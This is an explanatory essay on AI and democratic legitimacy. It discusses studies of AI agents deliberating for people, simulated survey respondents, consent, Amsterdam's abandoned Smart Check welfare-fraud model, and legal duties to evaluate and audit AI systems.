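When participants compared the three at the end, they rated direct discussion 7.6 out of 10 on average, agents 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. Most preferred to take part themselves. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

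The 68% matches the results of a questionnaire participants answered after each process. The same calculation gives about 58% for the final comparison and 40% for ratings during the discussions, so the size of the recovery depends considerably on the measure. "Direct" participation meant arguing with machines, and participants did not try a discussion with other people. When the researchers asked whether they would prefer such a discussion to being represented by agents, they split evenly.

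The fairness ratings do not show that everyone had equal influence. Participants could find the process fair even if a wordier agent had shifted the budget towards the preferences of the person it represented. About 80% of participants were at least moderately worried that people could manipulate such a system. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent may speak, but have not tested whether this would make influence more equal.

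### What happened on a public platform

Low and colleagues launched Habermolt, a website where agents deliberate while their users are away. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes. It regularly looks for open deliberations, joins those it judges it has enough notes for, and writes an opinion. The agents also propose and rank group statements, and the Schulze method determines the winner. When Low and colleagues reported on the site, it had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions across 140 deliberations.

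Opinions that agents wrote on their own were more alike than opinions that followed an interview on the specific topic. Their textual similarity averaged 0.745 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.649 for the interview-based opinions. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Longer notes about the user did not make opinions more distinctive. The comparison includes only 33 opinions from topic interviews, and people who complete an interview may have more unusual views. Still, the pattern suggests that when an agent has no information about its user's view on a topic, it writes the language model's usual answer.

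Users could correct everything their agents did, but of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site's own software, only eight had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or may never have looked. The tally also includes some preferences that nobody has expressed, even through an agent, because the software places each new statement in the middle of every agent's existing ranking until that agent updates the ranking.

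The winning statements also tended to be vague. The researchers compared ten ways of producing a statement, and the site's own method wrote the statements that the agents were most likely to recognise as their view. An AI system told to be specific wrote the proposals that officials could most easily act on, but the agents were less likely to recognise them as their own. Language models judged both qualities on ten deliberations, so the exact rankings are less reliable than the general trade-off.

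### A simulation of people nobody asked

Simulation requires no interviews. Flechtner tested whether groups of language models can reason together as people do, using 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies and 11 model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. In each run, five AI agents answered a survey twice, and in two of the three conditions they deliberated in between. Flechtner ran each combination of topic, configuration and condition five times, for a total of 1,980 runs, of which 1,320 included a deliberation.

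| Measure | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of discourse, from 0 to 4 | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Diversity of views at the start | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Change in diversity afterwards | +0.3 to +0.4 | −1.2 |
| Gain on the Deliberative Reason Index | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The agents gave reasons and treated each other with respect about as well as people do, but they started with about a third as much diversity. Their gain on the index was measured in agents given detailed instructions on how to deliberate, and its uncertainty range includes zero. The largest gain, about 0.24, was on a local question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. Scores fell on Swiss health care reform and a Swedish city's policy on begging. So the models did worst on questions where values conflict most, though 12 topics are too few to firmly establish this pattern.

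Some of the sameness comes from the set-up. Most groups had five agents based on the same model, with the same instructions and settings that minimised randomness. Groups that mixed models from different companies started at about 9.5, still only half the human level.

Flechtner tried to fix this with personas. For each of three topics, Flechtner sorted real assembly members into five clusters by their opinions, and a language model wrote a profile of each cluster. Each of the five agents then adopted one profile. In 60 runs, starting diversity rose to 27.7, well above the human level, but the Deliberative Reason Index did not improve. Human assembly members had mainly converged on policy preferences, whereas the agents came to agree more about the underlying considerations and their agreement on policies hardly changed.

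Two features of this experiment may have influenced the result. The instructions required each agent to hold its viewpoint "consistently" in both surveys and discussion, which discourages the changes of mind that the study was meant to detect. Each cluster also got one agent regardless of size. On one topic the clusters had 1, 2, 2, 10 and 14 members, so a single person got as much representation as a group of 14, which would make a simulated group more divided than the real one.

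### Can a model answer surveys for people?

Predicting survey answers is easier than reproducing a deliberation, and some results are impressive. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues gave a language model transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The model then predicted their answers to a long-running social survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. With only demographic facts about each person, the figure was 71%. The interviews therefore improved the predictions a lot, but a simulation of people who haven't been interviewed can't use them.

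*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (2025), by Peng, Gui and colleagues, is less encouraging. They built AI copies of survey participants from detailed earlier answers and compared the copies with the participants in 19 new studies. The correlation between a person's answers and their copy's averaged only about 0.2, and the copies' answers varied less than people's did. A correlation this low is compatible with a high rate of correct answers, because a program can often be right without telling people apart. If 85% of residents support a policy, a program that predicts "support" for everyone will be right 85% of the time but won't identify any opponents.

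Flechtner also cites a study by Kreia Umbelino and Veri that compared 54 language models with 526 members of real assemblies. On average, the models scored 0.18 on the Deliberative Reason Index and the people scored 0.34, though more than half of the models did about as well as people across all cases. The study found no clear improvement with a model's size or recency, though newer models may do better on all these tests.

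Simulated residents are probably most useful to a city before a consultation, when officials could use them to find confusing questions or objections they had missed. They are a poor substitute for asking housing applicants. Peng, Gui and colleagues found that simulated copies of people were more accurate for those with higher incomes, more education and moderate views, and many people who need city housing do not fit that description.

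### Would a perfect prediction amount to consent?

Suppose a future program could predict without error whether each housing applicant would agree with giving families priority, and it predicted that 70% would. The city would know what applicants think, but it would be wrong to announce that 70% had consented.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the classic reason in *The Original Position* (1973): a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". In his example, he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before he learned that it was valuable. A court could not make him sell it at that price on Wednesday merely because he would have accepted on Monday. Consent is an act that gives others a permission they did not have before, and someone can correctly predict a person's opinion without that person having given any permission.

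When a patient is unconscious and doctors cannot ask what she wants, they may base treatment on a prediction of what she would have wanted. A more accurate prediction would improve that decision, but an equally good prediction would not permit them to operate on a conscious patient without asking. On this reasoning, simulation is easiest to justify when nobody can ask the people concerned, as with the interests of future residents, and harder to justify for the city's applicants, most of whom the city can ask.

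Predicting people's present opinions may also be the wrong goal. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the view that collective decisions get their legitimacy from the quality of reasoning among participants who are open to changing their minds. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people who joined the discussion themselves changed their budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points, compared with 13.9 for those whose agents took part instead. A better program might predict what each applicant would think after deliberating. This would be a small-scale version of Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, and applicants would have to accept conclusions from arguments they had never heard.

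The same experiment offers some evidence that people want more than accuracy. Participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, and differences in perceived accuracy explained almost none of the gap in satisfaction between having an agent and taking part themselves. This suggests that better predictions alone would not close the gap, although the finding concerns satisfaction rather than consent, and participants could judge only whether an agent seemed accurate.

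Someone who knowingly appoints an agent gives some consent, as a shareholder does by appointing a proxy. How far that consent extends depends on whether the person knew which questions the agent would face, could see what it said, and had time to correct it. If a Habermolt user's agent joins a deliberation she has never heard of, she has authorised very little on that topic. *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland) would avoid this problem by limiting AI to helping people inform themselves and understand each other, without drawing conclusions for them.

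A city could still make good use of predictions by treating them as a reason to consult the people concerned. If a simulation suggests that people who have recently left hospital would object most strongly to the housing list, the city should invite some of them to the assembly. They may turn out to object to something else.

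## Who has the authority to accept a verdict, and how can it be challenged?

Suppose the city consults those people, and an excellent team of evaluators then concludes that the housing list is fair. Being right would not entitle the team to decide who gets a flat. A law professor watching a trial may reach a better verdict than the jury, but the jury's verdict still decides the case. A city council can also have the right to approve the list and make a serious mistake by approving it.

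The right to impose a verdict depends on its *legitimacy*, the standing that gives even people who disagree with it a reason to accept it. When people dispute the purpose itself, those who lose may reasonably still think the verdict was wrong, so they need a reason to accept it that doesn't depend on agreeing with it.

### Three grounds of legitimacy

One possible reason to accept a verdict is that the procedure behind it was fair. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling (2025) apply this idea to AI in *A Matter of Principle?*. They reject defining an aligned system as one that does what people intend, or as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. Both definitions give too little guidance to systems that affect many parties in many settings, and neither explains why the people affected should accept what a system does. For example, a housing applicant never uses the ranking software, so the intentions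 of the caseworkers who use it cannot justify the result to him.

Gabriel and Keeling propose that alignment means treating all affected people's claims fairly, and that a system should follow principles produced by a fair process. On this account, the ranking software could do exactly what the caseworkers want and still be misaligned, because it gives too little weight to the applicants' claims.

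The philosopher David Estlund objects in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that fairness alone cannot explain why a procedure has authority. Tossing a coin between two housing policies would be completely fair, since no resident would have more influence than any other. If people would still rather vote, they presumably expect voting to produce better decisions than chance. Gabriel and Keeling can partly answer this objection because they want principles that people can justify to each other, and a coin toss provides no justification.

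This leads to a second ground, that the people affected can accept the reasons for the verdict. John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that citizens who disagree about religion and philosophy should justify basic political decisions to each other with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. If a city puts families first for housing because a stable home helps children at school, a single man can recognise that reason even if he would weigh it differently. He may not recognise the city's reason if it is that scripture honours families.

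Steven Wall replied in *Is Public Justification Self-Defeating?* (2002) that some reasonable people reject this requirement, so it may fail its own test. Defenders can answer that anyone who rejects it is not reasonable in the relevant sense, but that secures agreement partly by definition. The requirement also leaves many disputes open. When the city has only one flat to allocate, "children need stability" and "people are dying outdoors" are both acceptable reasons, and the requirement does not determine which should take priority.

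A third ground is authorisation by an accountable institution. An elected council can settle the matter by voting, and residents can vote the councillors out. The legal scholar Lani Guinier described the limits of majority rule in *The Tyranny of the Majority* (1994). People can accept losing a vote more easily when they can expect to win others, but a permanent majority can ignore the same minority every time. Guinier was writing mainly about Black voters in the United States. People who depend on welfare or are homeless may be in a similar position, because they are few and other voters rarely share their problems.

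### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had about 35,000 welfare recipients when it tried to build a fair model for screening applications. Its caseworkers check every application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon applicants to city hall or visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

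In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the first screening. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* lists the aims in the city's internal documents. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, reject a higher share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and outperform its caseworkers. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

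The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, to calculate a risk score, and any score above 0.56 led to an investigation. The designers left out gender and nationality, and avoided postcodes because these can reveal ethnicity.

They then had to choose a definition of fairness. Lighthouse Reports compared four definitions using the city's first model:

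| What to compare | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the first three measures the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse, and by the fourth it treated Dutch applicants worse. The city chose the second measure because it wanted every group to bear the burden of wrongful investigations equally. This choice is defensible but open to objection. Because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants in these data had nothing to investigate, even if the city had equalised the second measure, a non-Dutch applicant who did not need investigating would still have been about 30% more likely to be flagged than a Dutch one.

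In autumn 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 the Council advised the city to stop. openresearch.amsterdam records three objections: variables such as year of birth were discriminatory, the use of personal data was disproportionate, and the city was using algorithms on citizens without transparency or democratic control. The Council also pointed out that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables and continued with the plan.

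The city's first bias test, in May 2022, used applications from the previous year. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they introduce an algorithm. The caseworkers' errors were instead biased against women and Dutch nationals.

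Analysts then changed how much each past case counted in training. For example, they gave less weight to cases in which an applicant with a non-Western nationality had needed investigating. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal treatment of large groups could hide unequal treatment of smaller ones, such as women with a migration background.

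In 2023 the city tried the new version on nearly 1,600 live applications. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly led to more investigations, and was barely better than the old process at finding applications that needed investigating. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The threshold for flagging was probably too low, because more than half of the training cases had needed investigating, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. That may explain the excess flags, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

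openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account, in which the model appeared to beat the old method, produced fewer false positives and had an inconclusive bias analysis. The accounts may differ because the comparison was weak. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. Pulitzer Center, however, reports that a person reviewed each application as well. On either account, the city could not rule out discrimination.

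Staff wanted about one more year to improve the model. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project instead, and the city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

| Step | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the purpose | Find incorrect applications with fewer investigations and no bias | The welfare department |
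| 2. Turn it into criteria | Equalise the share of each group wrongly flagged; drop age as a variable | City staff, partly in response to the Participation Council |
| 3. Gather evidence | Test on past applications, then a live pilot | Analysts and investigators |
| 4. Apply the criteria | Compare wrongful flags by nationality and gender | Analysts |
| 5. Weigh the results | Decide whether possible gains justified the risk of discrimination | Staff and the alderman, who disagreed |
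| 6. Accept or revise the verdict | Stop the project | The alderman, then the city council |

The tests could not settle whether Amsterdam should profile welfare applicants at all. Even if the pilot had halved the number of investigations and spread the errors evenly, the Participation Council could still have argued that a fraud rate of 3% did not justify scoring everyone. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. That would be a different purpose, and no bias test on Smart Check could have shown which purpose Amsterdam should pursue.

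The city consulted the people it planned to screen, but it treated their objection to the first step as advice about the second. Its elected councillors had even less chance to discuss the purpose, because they learned about the project in March 2023, after staff had worked on it for years. Councillor Elisabeth IJmker said the city had never settled political questions such as when profiling is justified.

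After ending the project, Amsterdam went back to screening by caseworkers, which its own analysis had found biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said this was "a bit like no decision". He has a point, because officials had to defend every flaw in the model, while the old process continued without anyone having to approve it. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council said the Council had always called the old process discriminatory.

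### Making evaluation a legal duty

Amsterdam tested Smart Check thoroughly because its officials chose to. Many organisations don't test their systems thoroughly, and some sign contracts that forbid them to. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a prominent law school that nearly signed a licence for an AI platform with a clause prohibiting any "test or review" of it. The school had the clause removed in last-minute negotiations.

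Ho and colleagues argue that governing AI well requires continuing evaluation grounded in law. Benchmarks are too narrow for this, because they rarely reflect how people use a system or how its performance changes over time. The researchers point out that public law already requires a good deal of evaluation. Under the current rules for American federal agencies, an agency that uses "high-impact" AI must:

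- test it before use in conditions that reflect the real world
- write an impact assessment stating its intended purpose, expected benefits and risks
- have an independent reviewer within the agency check that assessment
- monitor the system after deployment

Agencies must also make sure their contracts allow them to do this. Ho and colleagues want to combine such duties with pilots, randomised trials and quality checks, and to do more where the risk is higher. A randomised trial would have let Amsterdam compare Smart Check directly with caseworkers. The city could have assigned half the applications to each and investigated a random sample of those that each had passed.

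A lack of independence or resources can hinder review. An agency's internal reviewer may work for the same leaders who want the system to succeed, and an outside team needs money and access to data.

These duties can make an agency state a system's purpose without opening that purpose to debate. The written statement gives critics something to dispute, but the reviewer's job is to find gaps in the assessment. An older law, the Government Performance and Results Act, goes a little further. It requires federal agencies to consult Congress about their strategic plans and to consider the views of people those plans may affect. That allows some debate about an agency's goals, though a single screening model would probably be too small to appear in such a plan.

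Private developers have more control over how others judge them. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) objects that the companies that make and sell AI also play a leading part in designing and promoting its evaluations. The companies use the results as marketing and as evidence for or against regulation. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote the neutrality test on which its own models did well.

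Abdu and Jacobs think such tests gain undeserved authority when people call them *standards*. A technical standard is normally an agreed procedure that experts in a field have developed and a recognised body has approved. An evaluation may meet none of these conditions. If officials treat it as a standard anyway, decisions about privacy or civil rights move from lawmakers and specialists in those fields to AI experts.

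Developers have good reason to be involved, since they know their systems best and can test them before anyone else. A company can also write an honest and useful test. The objection is to letting it decide what counts as passing. A developer could supply the evidence while a regulator or a public buyer sets the criteria, roughly as a drug company runs a trial and a medicines agency decides whether to approve the drug.

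### What impact assessments and audits examine

The European Union's AI Act requires public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm those people could suffer, how humans will oversee the system, and what they will do if that harm occurs, including how people can complain. They must then notify a regulator of the results. Systems that help authorities decide who is eligible for welfare count as high-risk, so a new Smart Check would probably need one of these assessments.

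The duty does not apply yet. It was due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect that July moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The earlier date applies to uses such as welfare, and therefore to these assessments.

The assessment mostly takes the purpose as given. A city has to explain what could go wrong when it uses a system as intended, but doesn't have to show that the purpose is good. Fourie (2025), in *Deciding How to Respond*, similarly criticises the Act for having no mechanism to assess a system's benefits to society alongside its risks. Without one, an assessor can hardly judge whether catching a few more incorrect applications is worth the intrusion. The Act does prohibit some purposes outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring, but the legislators made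 those judgements themselves.

Since February 2024, a 2023 Connecticut law has required state agencies to assess an AI system before using it, to make sure it will not cause unlawful discrimination or disparate impact. The state's Department of Administrative Services must also keep assessing systems already in use. The law is stricter than a duty to describe risks, because an agency may not introduce a system that would break the rule. But the assessor is checking compliance with discrimination law, so a model that profiled every welfare applicant could pass if it did not discriminate unlawfully.

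New York City's law on hiring software is narrower still. Since July 2023, employers have needed a *bias audit* before they screen candidates with such software. An independent auditor compares how often the software selects people of each sex and ethnic group with the rate for the group it selects most often. The employer must publish a summary, but the law sets no pass mark. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used software that the law covers, but outsiders could not tell.

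None of these laws requires anyone to ask whether the purpose is worth pursuing. That may be sensible for an auditor, who has no mandate to choose a city's goals. But it means that a clean audit cannot resolve the objections of critics such as the Participation Council, and that an elected body should debate the purpose before the audit starts.

### How to challenge a system in use

The most familiar way to challenge a verdict is an individual appeal. Someone flagged by a model can ask a person to review the file, and may win if the data were wrong. In San Francisco, the person refused a housing referral cannot do even this. Where appeals exist, they usually test only whether officials applied the rule correctly. An applicant who thinks years spent homeless should count for more will lose if officials followed the rule.

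A right of appeal may also do little to make people accept a system they object to. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes research in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly raised benefit recipients' trust in the use of AI for welfare decisions and did not change their basic rejection of it. A real appeal that sometimes succeeded might do more.

Individual complaints become more informative when someone collects them. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which anyone affected by an AI system can report a bad experience. An administrator looks for patterns in the reports and acts when they meet certain conditions. US health agencies already use this approach for vaccine side effects. One report of heart inflammation proves little, but an unusually high number after the same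 vaccine is a reason to investigate.

Complaints can reveal problems that evaluators did not think to test for. Amsterdam's bias analysis left out whether applicants had children, and Lighthouse Reports later found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag parents. Suppose 300 of 1,000 applicants were parents, and 24 of the 40 applicants who complained about needless investigations were parents. Then 8% of parents would have complained, compared with about 2% of everyone else, and the city would know to check how the model treated parents.

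But complaints are a poor measure of how common a problem is. Parents might complain more readily, and people who depend on the welfare office may be afraid to complain. Dai and colleagues note that the administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outside body such as a charity. For a welfare model, an outside body seems best, since applicants might not trust the office that investigates them.

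Scheduled revision can include the system's purpose. A city council could approve a model for two years, after which the city would have to stop using it unless the council voted to renew it. The model's supporters would then have to make their case again, and its opponents wouldn't have to force a debate. Renewal could easily become a formality if councillors saw only the latest accuracy figures. They should also see the complaints, the objections that the city rejected, and at least one other use for the same money.

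### Can the losers accept the result?

Even with all these routes, some people will lose. Political scientists call the losing side's willingness to accept a decision as legitimate *losers' consent*. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hearing from other people could increase it.

The 181 American participants voted on three proposals, one of which was to raise the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour. About half had first spent around 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. Separately, the researchers chose about half of the participants to explore a chart of other participants, arranged by their predicted support for each proposal. This group could read and hear excerpts from interviews, including at least three from across the range of opinion. Everyone then saw a simulated decision that went against their own view.

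People who used the chart reported trusting the decision more (by 0.71 standard deviations) and better understanding how it was made (by 0.77). They were also more willing to comply (by 0.34), though this result was less certain. Their support for the policies did not measurably change, so they seem to have become more accepting only of the process.

The interview made people feel more heard but had no significant effect on most other outcomes. It also seems to have weakened the chart's effect. Among people who had given an interview, the chart raised trust by only about 0.2 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested and so took defeat harder. If so, a city that invites long personal testimony should expect more disappointment when it decides against the people who gave it.

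Nothing was at stake in these decisions, and people who did not see the chart learned almost nothing about the other participants, so a simple page of arguments might also have helped. To make everyone lose, the researchers chose which profiles each person saw so that average support matched the result they had fixed in advance. This is normal in an experiment, but trust in the process rose even though nobody's vote could affect the outcome. A survey showing that residents trust a procedure is therefore weak evidence that the procedure deserves their trust.

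### A citizens' council for AI constitutions

Most of these routes concern systems that a public body uses. The companies that write constitutions for general-purpose chatbots have no comparable authorisation from the public. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a People's AI Constitution Council for the United States. It would have 100 randomly selected members who represent the country, serve for two years and begin with a three-month briefing.

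The Council would choose three constitutions from drafts submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had collected at least 100,000 signatures. To sell a model to the federal government, a company would have to train it on one of the three. The company could still train other models differently, or give up federal contracts. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, would analyse the drafts and the resulting models, and could recall the Council if new capabilities made a constitution inadequate.

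Unlike most minipublics, this one would make decisions with direct consequences. Random selection gives it a claim to fairness, and a law establishing it would authorise it. Its members should also have to publish their reasons, including those of the minority, because a company or citizen who dislikes the result would otherwise have little basis for challenging it.

Companies would keep considerable influence. They would write some of the drafts, and industry experts would help prepare the briefing. Each company could also pick whichever of the three constitutions suited it best. Suppose one required equal space for each side of a political question, another required answers to follow the evidence, and the third left the choice to the developer. The Council would have ruled out more extreme options, but the companies would still decide how their chatbots answered a question about global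 warming. Frazier would let later Councils amend or replace the constitutions. The first Council would also need the power to amend the drafts or reject them all if its members were to have a real say in what the models are for.
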